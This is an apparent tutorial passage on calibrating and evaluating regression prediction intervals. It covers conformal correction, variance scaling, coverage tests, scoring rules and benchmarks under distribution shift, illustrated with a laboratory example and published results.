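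The opposite fault occurs when a deep ensemble has memorized some of the noise in its training data. Suppose the laboratory's five networks predict a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, with the same means as before. At x = 5 the standard deviation is 0.53 and the uncorrected interval is ± 1.05, which contains 71% of new measurements. If the calibration inputs are similar to this one, q is about 3.67 and the corrected interval is ± 1.96.

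At x = 14 this ensemble's corrected interval is 33 ± 5.5, which just contains the true value of 38, but only by luck. The same correction applied to the ensemble with the right noise variance gives 33 ± 3.3, which does not contain 38. The large q made up for a noise estimate that was too small, but it also multiplied the disagreement between the networks. Two ensembles whose calibrated intervals are identical at x = 5 can therefore have very different intervals at x = 14.

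### Conformalised quantile regression

For a quantile model, Romano and colleagues score each case by its signed distance from the nearer bound:

score = the larger of (lower bound − y) and (y − upper bound)

The score is positive if y is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. The corrected interval runs from the lower bound minus q to the upper bound plus q.

Suppose the laboratory's quantile model gives bounds of 18.5 and 21.5 at x = 5, and is too narrow by the same amount at other inputs. A reading of 22 scores 0.5 and a reading of 20 scores −1.5. The 95th smallest of 99 scores, q, would be about 0.46, which moves the bounds to 18.04 and 21.96. If the original bounds had been 17.5 and 22.5, q would be about −0.54 and the interval would shrink to the same bounds. A model that returns only a prediction is a special case in which both bounds equal the prediction and the score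 is the absolute error.

In 2019, Romano and colleagues compared this method with others on 11 datasets at the 90% level, averaging over 20 random splits. They divided each training set equally between fitting and calibration, and reported interval widths relative to the average absolute value of the target.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Network, constant margin | 89.9% | 2.16 |
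| Network, margin scaled by predicted error | 90.0% | 1.81 |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Quantile network, corrected | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Quantile forest, corrected | 90.3% | 1.41 |

The corrected quantile models had narrower intervals than the uncorrected ones, despite training on half as much data. Part of the reason is that a negative q can shrink intervals that are too wide. Romano and colleagues also tuned the quantile levels for the corrected models by cross-validation, which doesn't affect the guarantee.

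The weaker result for scaled margins does not necessarily apply when the scale is the standard deviation of an ensemble or a Gaussian process. In that comparison, a second model learned the scale from the first model's errors on the training data. A flexible network makes training errors close to zero, so they reveal little about where new errors will be large. The standard deviation of an ensemble or a Gaussian process does not come from training errors in this way. *A Gentle Introduction* still prefers quantile regression where possible, because a standard deviation need not have any fixed relation to the quantiles of the measured value.

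The score can also include a term for the local width. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) found that the simple shift typically gave tighter intervals than a competing conformal quantile method. Dewolf and colleagues likewise report that extra scaling widens the intervals without making them much more reliable.

The simple shift controls only the total number of misses, not how they split between the two sides. In the skewed-noise example from the section on quantile regression, readings start at 19 and have a long upper tail. If the model has the right lower bound, 19.03, but puts the upper bound at 21.5 instead of 22.69, the shift moves the bounds to about 18.5 and 22.0, and every miss is then on the high side.

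Romano and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates each bound separately, with its own scores. It would restore the laboratory's interval of 19.03–22.69, which is slightly wider but splits the misses evenly. In their experiments, this version increased the quantile network's average width from 1.40 to 1.58. It also needs at least 39 calibration cases instead of 19 for a 95% interval with 2.5% of misses on each side. For the planner who worries only about early bearing failures, the extra width would probably be worth it.

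### Variance scaling

A simpler correction multiplies every standard deviation by one factor s, chosen to give the held-out data the highest likelihood under a normal distribution. The solution is

s² = average of (y − μ(x))² / σ(x)²

and the 95% interval is μ(x) ± 1.96 sσ(x). For the ensemble that predicted a variance of 0.25, s is about 1.87 and the interval at x = 5 is again ± 1.96. When errors are normal after dividing by σ(x), variance scaling and the scaled conformal score agree, apart from sampling noise.

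Variance scaling and conformal prediction give different intervals when the errors are not normal. Suppose the laboratory's noise has a standard deviation of 1 but follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Variance scaling leaves the 95% interval at ± 1.96, which contains 93.7% of measurements, and its 99% interval contains only 97.4%. The conformal q is a quantile of the actual errors, so it adapts to the tails.

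Outliers cause a larger difference. If a misplaced decimal point turned one of the 99 calibration readings from 23 into 230, as in the section on quantile regression, variance scaling would widen the 95% interval to ± 41. The conformal interval wouldn't change, because the correct reading's error was already among the few largest.

Variance scaling uses every error, whereas the conformal method uses only one position in the sorted list. With 99 normal errors, the variance-scaled margin has a sampling error of about 7%, against 10% for the conformal margin. Variance scaling also returns a complete distribution, so users can compute an interval at any level. It may therefore be the better choice for a laboratory with 15 spare measurements and good reason to believe that its errors are normal, although it does not guarantee coverage.

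### Before and after on ten datasets

In 2021 Dewolf and colleagues tested how much correction changes each family's intervals. They computed 90% prediction intervals on ten datasets of 135 to 52,397 cases. They split each dataset at random 50 times, keeping 20% for testing. The uncorrected models trained on all the remaining data, while the corrected models trained on half of it and used the other half for calibration.

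Before correction, average coverage ranged from 81% to 99.7% across datasets for the quantile network, from 88% to 99.5% for the deep ensemble, and from 89% to 98% for the variational sparse Gaussian process. After correction, coverage was between 89% and 91% for all three on every dataset. The table shows four of the datasets, with interval widths in standard deviations of the target.

| Data | Method | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width before | Width after |
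|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship compressor | Quantile network | 99.7% | 90.0% | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| | Deep ensemble | 99.5% | 90.0% | 1.92 | 1.51 |
| | Sparse Gaussian process | 90.2% | 90.0% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Power plant | Quantile network | 91.9% | 90.0% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| | Deep ensemble | 94.0% | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| | Sparse Gaussian process | 92.3% | 90.1% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Robot arm | Quantile network | 90.8% | 89.9% | 0.86 | 1.08 |
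| | Deep ensemble | 94.8% | 90.2% | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| | Sparse Gaussian process | 89.1% | 90.1% | 2.94 | 3.02 |
| Road traffic | Quantile network | 80.7% | 90.0% | 2.07 | 2.94 |
| | Deep ensemble | 88.4% | 89.8% | 2.23 | 2.57 |
| | Sparse Gaussian process | 94.0% | 89.2% | 3.45 | 3.16 |

On the compressor data, correction reduced the standard deviation of the Gaussian process's coverage across the 50 splits from 13 percentage points to 0.8, although the model had seemed not to need correction.

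On the robot arm, the deep ensemble's intervals became much wider even though its coverage fell, because it had less training data. With half the data, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 93%, so it needed wider intervals to reach 90% coverage. Dewolf and colleagues found that models that were already well calibrated tended to give narrower intervals without correction, since they could train on all the data. Training on 75% of the data instead of 50% made corrected intervals 7% narrower on average, with no significant change in coverage. The right split depends on the size of the dataset, but holding out half is probably too much when data are plentiful.

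The Gaussian process explained only about a fifth of the variance on the robot arm data. Its intervals were about three standard deviations wide before and after correction, which is close to the width someone would get by ignoring the inputs.

Because comment counts on Facebook posts are strongly skewed, the deep ensemble's intervals for them were about a hundred times too wide. After correction, their coverage was 90.1%, but they were still too wide. On the same data, correction reduced the Gaussian process's average interval width from 2.57 to 0.79.

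Later results on familiar data agree. In a 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, conformalised quantile regression raised the average coverage of 95% intervals from boosted trees from 81% to 96%, and scaled scores raised the average coverage of a Gaussian process's intervals from 93% to 96%. Lawal and colleagues did not test variance scaling.

### Splitting by engine instead of by row

All of these experiments depend on the calibration cases being as unfamiliar to the model as the new cases will be. A random split can violate this condition without any visible sign. Lawal and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark shows the damage in detail in its turbofan experiment, where a model predicts how many flight cycles an engine has left before failure.

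The experiment compared two ways of calibrating the same conformal methods. One calibration set consisted of whole engines that the model had never seen. The other was a random sample of rows, so most engines had rows in both the training and calibration sets. The data splits, random seeds and tuned settings were otherwise identical, and each comparison was repeated ten times. All tests used new engines and a 95% level. The worst band is the range of remaining life with the lowest coverage, and interval widths are given as shares of the target's range.

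| Method | Calibrated on | Coverage | Worst band | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant margin | Whole engines | 96% | 90% | 0.66 |
| | Rows | 90% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | Whole engines | 95% | 85% | 0.54 |
| | Rows | 93% | 81% | 0.48 |
| Gaussian process, scaled | Whole engines | 96% | 91% | 0.74 |
| | Rows | 91% | 80% | 0.52 |

Average coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and by as much as 12 in the worst band. Rows from familiar engines are easier to predict, so q is too small for new ones. Checking coverage on another random sample of rows would not reveal the problem, because those rows would be just as easy.

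The remedy is to split the data by whatever unit will be new in use, such as the engine. Twenty held-out engines with 200 rows each are closer to 20 independent cases than to 4,000. One way to get an exact coverage guarantee is to calibrate on one random row from each held-out engine, which requires at least 19 engines at a 95% level.

Matlia, Moya and Lin (2026), in *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles*, treat simulations of physical systems in a similar way. Their ensemble predicts a whole output curve for each input. The exchangeable unit is the input together with its curve, so points on the same curve can depend on each other in any way. They prove a lower bound on the expected share of points covered on a new curve, which allows some curves to have many misses and others none. Covering every point on a curve at once is a stronger requirement and generally needs wider intervals.

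### What correction cannot do

Conformal calibration guarantees coverage only on average, so it would barely change the intervals of the Gaussian process in the previous section, which covered 95.1% of measurements overall but 73.6% where data were sparse. Scaled scores help only if σ(x) is larger where the errors are larger, and in this model σ(x) is the same everywhere.

Correction also cannot move an interval that is in the wrong place. The margin q is calculated from errors on the calibration inputs and is the same at every new input. On Lawal and colleagues' simulated buildings with 40% glazing, intervals covered 2% of the true values with the uncorrected tree models, 3% with a constant conformal margin and 4% with conformalised quantile regression.

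Weighted and adaptive conformal methods relax the assumption of exchangeability. Weighted methods give more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new input, so they need calibration cases near it. Adaptive methods update the margin as outcomes arrive, so they need measurements from the new conditions.

The laboratory's tree model gives an interval of [27, 31] at x = 14, and the calibration cases between 0 and 10 would change it by a few tenths at most. The interval would need a q of 7 to reach 38. The same q would widen the interval at x = 5 from about 4 to 18, almost the whole range of the function over the training data.

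## Checking calibration before use

Checking corrected intervals requires a second held-out set, because the correction chose the margin to fit the calibration cases. Data used for tuning are also unsuitable. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) point out in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* that adjusting two settings of Monte Carlo dropout can bring its coverage on the tuning data close to almost any value. The first test should use data that resemble the training data, since intervals that fail there are unlikely to work on shifted data.

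### Counting the hits

Suppose the laboratory tests its 95% intervals on 100 new measurements and 90 fall inside. If the real coverage were 95%, the number of misses would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The probability of ten or more misses would be about 0.03, so this result is fairly strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Nine misses would be much less clear evidence, because the probability of nine or more is 0.06.

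Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the real coverage were 90% instead of 95%, the laboratory would see ten or more misses in 100 cases only 55% of the time, so it would overlook the fault almost half the time. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of the measured coverage falls from 2.2 percentage points to 0.7, which makes a five-point gap hard to overlook. These figures assume independent cases. If 100 rows come from four engines, the effective sample size is closer to four.

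Recording which side of the interval each miss falls on can reveal bias. Suppose all the laboratory's predictions are too low by 1. A conformal margin of ± 2.65 would restore 95% coverage, but the intervals would be 35% wider than necessary and nearly all the missed measurements would lie above them. Haußmann and colleagues recommend testing for bias alongside coverage, using the pull, which is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the predictions are unbiased and the errors are normal, the pulls have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here the mean pull would be 1, and adding 1 to every prediction would correct the bias without widening the intervals.

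### 59 hits without a miss

The binomial test assumes the intervals are sound unless the data show otherwise, but a regulator often wants evidence that coverage is at least 95%. If coverage were below 95%, the probability of N hits in N cases would be below 0.95ᴺ. This first drops under 5% at N = 59, so 59 hits in 59 cases show at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence. A plan that allows one miss needs 93 cases, and one that allows two needs 124. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding cases after a miss until the test passes would reduce the actual confidence below 95%.

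Intervals with exactly 95% coverage pass this test only 5% of the time. The laboratory's 99% interval, ± 2.58, would pass 55% of the time, and its 99.9% interval, ± 3.29, would pass 94% of the time. Anyone who must pass the test therefore has to issue intervals wider than 95% coverage requires.

Nuclear licensing uses the same pair of numbers, known as the 95/95 criterion. If the boiling water around a fuel rod stops carrying heat away efficiently, the rod's surface heats up and may weaken or melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore looks for a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest rod in the core does not reach this point. Section 4.4 of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, last revised in March 2007, sets out the criterion. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a Westinghouse reactor, applies it to the most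 limiting fuel rod. The 95% probability is a share of outcomes, like coverage, while the 95% confidence level allows for the limited data behind that share, which a coverage figure alone does not.

Engineers who simulate accidents use the same arithmetic. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a paper on loss-of-coolant accidents, gives 1 − γᴺ as the confidence that the highest of N results exceeds a fraction γ of all possible results, which again leads to 59 simulator runs. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and fit with existing regulation. But the bound is rough. If the results are normally distributed, their true 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 59 is typically 2.27 standard deviations above the mean, and nine times in ten it lies between 1.65 and 3.13.

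The laboratory could set its margin in the same way, using the largest of 59 absolute calibration errors. This gives at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence, whatever the noise distribution. With normal errors, the margin would typically be ± 2.5 instead of ± 1.96.

Machine learning is now used to predict the critical heat flux, the quantity behind the fuel criterion, at which the transition occurs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) describes an international benchmark for these predictions. Its first phase drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions, and its second includes a major task on the models' uncertainty. A committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers is also working towards standards for judging the credibility of such models.

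### Coverage within groups and across levels

Average coverage can hide intervals that are too narrow for some measurements and too wide for others. This happened with the sparse Gaussian process, whose intervals covered only 73.6% of measurements where data were sparse. Computing coverage separately for groups chosen in advance, such as ranges of temperature or age, can reveal these errors.

Small groups can look miscalibrated by chance. In a group of 20 cases with well-calibrated 95% intervals, three or more misses occur 7.5% of the time, and among five such groups, at least one will have that many about a third of the time. Four or more misses would be better grounds for concern, since a well-calibrated group produces them less than 2% of the time. A group with a real coverage of 73.6% would produce them about 81% of the time, so even 20 cases can reveal a large calibration error.

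An interval can also be right at one level and wrong at others. With the Laplace noise from the previous section, intervals that assume a normal distribution have this coverage:

| Nominal level | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage | 61% | 90% | 94% | 97% |

Checking coverage only at the 90% level would not reveal the laboratory's miscalibration. A reliability curve, which plots actual coverage against the nominal level, would reveal it. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, but the laboratory's would start above the diagonal, cross it near 90% and end below it.

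The probability integral transform checks calibration at every probability level at once. For each test case, it is the probability that the model gave to values below the measured one. If the model predicts a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 1, a reading of 21 gives 0.84. When the predicted distributions are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a histogram of the values, peaks at both ends mean that the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means that they are too wide, and a slope means that the predictions are biased. If the model predicted a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true one was 1, about a third of the values would fall below 0.025 or above 0.975, instead of the expected 5%.

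An even histogram can still result from opposite errors that cancel out, as Sluijterman and colleagues showed in 2021 with simulated data. The noise in their data had a standard deviation of 0.1 + x², but both methods they compared assumed constant noise. Because they knew the true function, they could calculate coverage at each input, averaged over 100 simulated datasets. On the usual test, 90% intervals had an average coverage of 86% with an ensemble trained on resampled data and 83% with Monte Carlo dropout. But the ensemble's coverage at individual inputs was typically about 10 percentage points from the target, compared with about 7 for dropout, so choosing by average coverage would have picked the method with larger errors at individual inputs.

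In another of their experiments, the training data were sparse near the middle of the range. This time dropout's average coverage was closer to the 80% target, at 83% against the ensemble's 87%. But dropout's confidence intervals for the true function narrowed where data were scarce, while the ensemble's correctly widened. This difference barely affected the coverage of new measurements because the noise was much larger than the uncertainty about the function.

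A single test set is a poor check of epistemic uncertainty. Sluijterman and colleagues give the example of a line through the origin with an unknown slope. Suppose a method's 95% confidence interval contains the true slope for exactly 95% of training sets. For any one training set, the interval either contains the true slope or does not, so the resulting band covers the true line at every nonzero input or at none. The measured coverage is therefore 100% or 0%, and measuring the 95% would require many training sets.

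Simulation can show whether prediction intervals are calibrated for individual inputs as well as on average. In one study, researchers fitted one random forest to the Boston house prices to serve as the true function, and a second to the squared errors to serve as the noise variance. They then generated new prices many times and repeated the whole training procedure on each set. Average coverage was close to the target, but the intervals were too wide or too narrow for almost every house. Particle physicists run similar checks, called multi-closure tests, which Haußmann and colleagues describe as a way to study repeated experiments when only one real dataset exists. The results depend on the assumed true function and noise, so the simulation tests the method more than the particular model the laboratory wants to use.

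### Width, and whether it tracks the errors

Once coverage is acceptable, interval width should be checked next. The median and a high percentile are more informative than the mean, which a few enormous intervals can dominate. Both should be compared with the largest useful width, fixed before any results exist, and with the width of an interval that ignores the inputs. For the laboratory, the interval that ignores the inputs runs from about 10 to 30, so a 4-wide interval at x = 5 is a clear improvement. An interval nearly 20 wide would mean that the model had learned almost nothing.

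If the widths vary, wider intervals should go with larger errors. A common measure is the rank correlation between width and absolute error, but even perfect intervals do not reach 1. In the earlier example with three times as much noise above x = 5 as below it, intervals based on the exact noise levels have a rank correlation of about 0.51, because many errors at the noisier inputs are small by chance. With constant noise, the ideal widths are all the same, so there is no ranking to test. The 0.65 that Lawal and colleagues found for ensembles under severe shift is therefore hard to judge without knowing what a perfect method could have scored.

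A check that is easier to interpret is to sort the test cases by interval width, divide them into fifths and compare the typical error in each. If the errors in the widest fifth are no larger than those in the narrowest, the varying width carries no useful information, and a constant margin would be simpler.

### Three scores

Scores combine coverage and width into one number, which can be used to rank methods. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. Coverage lacks this property, since someone can reach 95% coverage by issuing extremely wide intervals 95% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery treat high scores as good, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the recent literature treats low scores as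 good, as do all the scores below.

The interval score for an interval from l to u at the level 1 − α is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer bound, if y is outside)

At the 95% level, α is 0.05, so each unit by which an observation falls outside the interval adds 40 to the score. The score is 40 times the sum of the pinball losses of the two bounds, so the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles minimise its expected value. The laboratory's ideal interval at x = 5 has an expected score of 4.68, of which 3.92 is width.

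The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) needs a full predicted distribution. If F(z) is the predicted probability of a value below z, the score is

∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

where the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the measured value. For a prediction without any spread it equals the absolute error, and it has the same unit as y. It is also twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels, so it rewards a good central prediction as much as good tails. For a normal prediction, with z = (y − μ)/σ, φ the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability, it becomes

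σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) print this formula with the opposite sign in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, but still treat low values as good. Anyone who copies the formula should check that the result is positive.

The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability density the model assigned to the measured value. For a normal prediction, it grows with the square of the error measured in predicted standard deviations, so it penalizes confident errors most heavily. It also depends on the assumed distribution and the unit of measurement, so a single value is meaningless without another to compare it with. A better likelihood may also come from more accurate predictions alone. Sluijterman and colleagues give the 2016 paper that introduced Monte Carlo dropout as an example. Dropout matched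 or beat the likelihood of older methods on all ten datasets, but it also had smaller errors on nine of them, so it is unclear whether its uncertainty estimates were better.

### Scoring the intervals at x = 14

The true value at x = 14 is 38. Both Gaussian processes use the squared exponential kernel, with a signal variance of 4 for the tight one and 100 for the wide one. The last two columns are blank for the quantile models because two bounds do not determine a distribution.

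| Method | 95% interval | Interval score | CRPS | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, wide | [1.8, 40.9] | 39 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| Deep ensemble | [29.6, 36.4] | 71 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Quantile network | [30.5, 34.5] | 144 | – | – |
| Quantile tree | [27, 31] | 284 | – | – |
| Gaussian process, tight | [17.0, 25.7] | about 500 | 15.4 | 29.8 |

The least informative interval has the best (lowest) interval score. The ensemble's interval is 6.8 wide and misses the observed value by 1.6, which adds 64, for a total of 70.8. The wide Gaussian process interval scores 39, all from its width. At the 95% level, a miss of one unit adds as much to the score as 40 units of width, so a wide interval that contains the value can score better than a narrow one that slightly misses it.

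The result also depends on a single true value, 38. If it had been 37, the ensemble would have scored 31 and ranked first. The ensemble scores better than the wide Gaussian process for any true value between about 28.8 and 37.2, and 38 is just outside that range. The example shows how the score works, but one case is very weak evidence about which method is better.

The ensemble has a clearly better CRPS because this score also counts the central quantiles, and the ensemble's central prediction is 5 away from the truth while that of the wide Gaussian process is almost 17 away. The wide Gaussian process is narrowly ahead on log-likelihood, and it is also ahead on the interval score. Which ranking is right depends on the use. Someone who needs a bound that holds would choose the wide interval, if either, and someone who needs a best guess would choose the ensemble.

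The scores don't show whether an interval is good enough to use. The Gaussian process with the straight-line kernel gives about 38 ± 2.0 and has an interval score of 4, so all five methods in the table do badly by comparison. If the laboratory had set a maximum useful width of 10, the interval from the best of the five would be about four times too wide.

These cases also have a large effect on an average. If one query in 100 resembled x = 14 and the rest were ideal, the mean interval score of the tight Gaussian process would rise from 4.7 to about 9.6, and that one query would contribute more than half of the total. A mean score should therefore be reported with the few cases that contribute most to it.

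### When calibration statistics disagree

Many papers summarize calibration by comparing predicted variances with squared errors. One way is to compare the root mean variance with the root mean squared error over the whole test set; their relative difference should be 0. Another is to average the squared pulls, which should give 1. Both tests follow from the same model of the errors, so they should agree.

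Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, tested the two calibration statistics on nine sets of predictions from chemistry and materials science, whose uncertainties earlier researchers had calibrated. The statistics disagreed on five of the nine. For example, a set of 13,885 molecular energies passed on the mean squared pull, which was 0.97 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.01, a range that includes the target of 1. The same set narrowly failed on the other statistic, whose interval of −0.68 to −0.001 just excludes 0. The two statistics agreed on only 14 of 33 further materials datasets.

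The disagreement came mostly from heavy tails. A few very large predicted uncertainties can dominate the mean variance, but they contribute almost nothing to the mean squared pull because they appear in the denominator of the pulls. When Pernot removed the 5% of cases with the largest uncertainties, agreement improved notably for three of the five disputed sets. In the other two, the errors had heavy tails, which disturb both statistics. A single bad reading can also distort a mean of squares. If the laboratory's misplaced decimal point, 230 instead of 23, occurred among 100 test readings at x = 5, it would raise the mean squared pull from about 1 to about 440. Coverage would stay the same because 23 was already outside the interval.

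Confidence intervals do not make these statistics reliable. Pernot simulated perfectly calibrated datasets of 5,000 cases and computed 95% intervals by bootstrapping (resampling the data many times). With the heaviest-tailed errors, the test accepted only about 65% of these datasets instead of 95%. Pernot prefers the squared pulls when there is a choice, and considers prediction intervals the most promising solution. With prediction intervals, an outlier counts as one miss however far out it lies.

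The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) sorts test cases into bins by predicted standard deviation, compares the root mean variance with the root mean squared error in each bin, and averages the absolute relative differences. This can reveal faults that an overall average hides, but because the differences are absolute, chance alone keeps the ENCE above zero. For a perfectly calibrated model with normal errors, it is about 0.06 with 100 cases per bin and 0.13 with 20, so the same predictions look worse when the user chooses more bins. Pernot objects that the ENCE has no fixed reference value, so the number alone is not enough to tell whether a model passes.

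Wibbeke and colleagues nevertheless recommend the ENCE after comparing 13 measures on 26 datasets, using deep ensembles. When they ranked the datasets by each measure, the scoring rules often gave different rankings from the measures based on bins or several nominal levels. They also tested four recalibration methods, and for nearly every dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another worsened. An author can therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by reporting only a favourable measure.

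They then took perfectly calibrated predictions and multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9. The binned measures almost always detected the change, but the scoring rules generally changed by less than the 3% that counted as detection, because a proper score is almost flat near its optimum. In the laboratory example, intervals 10% too narrow at x = 5 have 92.2% coverage instead of 95%, yet their expected interval score rises only 2%, from 4.68 to 4.78. Coverage is therefore better for finding mild miscalibration, while scores are suited to comparing methods.

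Another of their tests is harder to interpret. The researchers multiplied every prediction by 0.9, and when several scoring rules gave the scaled predictions better scores, they counted this as a mistake. But scaling also shrinks the random part of each prediction by 10%. It lowers the expected squared error whenever the true value is less than about 4.4 standard deviations of that random part from zero, so some of the better scores may have been correct.

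The ENCE's good record in these tests is compatible with Pernot's objection. It can show that one model is better calibrated than another on the same cases with the same bins, which is what Wibbeke and colleagues tested. Before using it as a pass mark, the laboratory would have to simulate errors from its own predicted distributions to find the value a well-calibrated model would get. Wibbeke and colleagues suggest at least 500 to 1,000 test cases, with about 100 per bin, though they call the per-bin figure an educated guess.

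The other metric they favour, the coverage width-based criterion, multiplies the average width by a penalty when coverage is below the nominal level. With their setting, the penalty is 1 at 95% coverage, 2.6 at 94% and 13 at 90%. In a test of 100 cases, one extra miss by chance could therefore more than double the score.

### What to report

A short report that lets someone else judge the intervals would contain the following:

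- How the test cases were chosen, how many independent units they contain (engines, not rows), and confirmation that they played no part in training, tuning or calibration.
- The number of hits and cases at the nominal level, with misses above and below counted separately. "90 of 100, all ten misses high" is more useful than "90%".
- The confidence level, if the claim is that coverage is at least some value, and the number of misses the test plan allowed.
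- Coverage and case counts for each group named in advance, and a reliability curve or histogram across levels.
- The median width and the 95th percentile of the widths, next to the largest useful width and the width of an interval that ignores the inputs.
- The typical error in each fifth of the cases, sorted by width.
- The mean interval score, with the same score for a simple baseline and the share that comes from the worst 1% of cases. The CRPS or log-likelihood belongs here too if the model predicts a full distribution.
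- Every calibration statistic computed, including the unfavourable ones, with the number of bins.
- Any change made to the model after seeing these results. After such a change the old test set has become tuning data, and the checks need new cases.

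## Testing the intervals under distribution shift

The checks in the previous section use test cases that resemble the training data, so they cannot show how the laboratory's intervals will perform at x = 14, where the laboratory has no measurements. But it can hold back the measurements nearest to x = 14, train on the others, and count how many of the held-back values fall inside the intervals.

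### Building a shifted test

Suppose the laboratory's 400 measurements are evenly spaced from x = 0 to x = 10. It trains a deep ensemble on the 300 below x = 7.5 and tests it on the 100 above. If the networks flatten out past 7.5 as they did past 10 in the earlier example, the 95% intervals will contain about 69% of the held-back measurements.

Coverage would fall steadily with distance from the training data, which that average does not show. It would be about 91% half a unit past the edge of the data, 80% at one unit, 46% at two units and 31% at x = 10. A plot of coverage against distance is therefore more useful than a single figure. The laboratory could also use the plot to estimate how far beyond its data it could use this model, which is about half a unit if it can accept 90% coverage.

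The test should reach at least as far beyond the training data as the intended use will. The query at x = 14 is four units past the last measurement, but a cut at 7.5 tests only the first 2.5 units. The laboratory would have to train on the 240 measurements below x = 6 to test all four units. The smaller training set makes this test somewhat pessimistic, but it may also be optimistic in another respect, because the function could behave differently between 10 and 14 than between 6 and 10. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, while passing it is weaker evidence in its favour.

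Tuning and calibration must use only data from the training side of the cut, because the laboratory will have no data at x = 14 to tune on.

Lawal and colleagues built their October 2026 benchmark along these lines, with three degrees of shift for each dataset:

- In distribution: a random split of the rows on the near side of a threshold, 70% for training and 30% for testing.
- Soft shift: training and test data both cover the full range, but the test data concentrate at the far end. A row goes into the training set with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.5z)), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the shift variable exceeds its mean. For the laboratory, this would put 93% of the measurements near x = 0 in the training set, half of those near x = 5, and 7% of those near x = 10.
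- Hard shift: everything up to the threshold is for training and everything beyond it is for testing.

If the shift variable is a model input, the soft version is a pure covariate shift because selection depends only on the inputs, and the hard version is extrapolation.

### Seven engineering datasets

The table shows the hard shift for each dataset. The last column is the median growth in root-mean-square error from the in-distribution test to the hard one, across the 11 methods that always return an interval.

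| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on | Error grew by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days | 3.6 |
| Heating load of buildings | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing | 5.6 |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 |
| Resistance of yacht hulls | Froude number (scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 70 |
| Ship compressor wear | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 |
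| Remaining life of turbofans | Engines with compressor faults | Engines with compressor and fan faults | 1.4 |
| Air-quality sensor | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 |

The first five are extrapolations, and the last two are conditional shifts.

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods. Besides those described earlier, they included a Bayesian neural network, which learns a normal distribution for every weight, and NGBoost, which uses boosted trees to predict the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Four of the 12 use held-out data to correct their intervals. One of these, a weighted form of conformalised quantile regression, gave no answer for an average of 85% of hard-shift cases, so the next table leaves it out.

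The Gaussian process was sparse, with 200 inducing points, only when there were more than 2,000 training rows. Under hard shift, this applied to the power plant, compressor, turbofan and air-quality data. It was exact on the other three datasets, so its averages combine sparse and exact results.

For each dataset and degree of shift, the researchers trained every method five times with different random seeds, on at most 3,000 rows. They chose the settings by interval score on part of the training data. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, averaged over the seven datasets. The worst group is the subgroup, such as a band of ages or speeds, with the lowest coverage. Width is given as a share of the target's range.

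| Method | In distribution | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
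| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Boosted trees, constant conformal margin | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Boosted trees, conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process, scaled conformal margin | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

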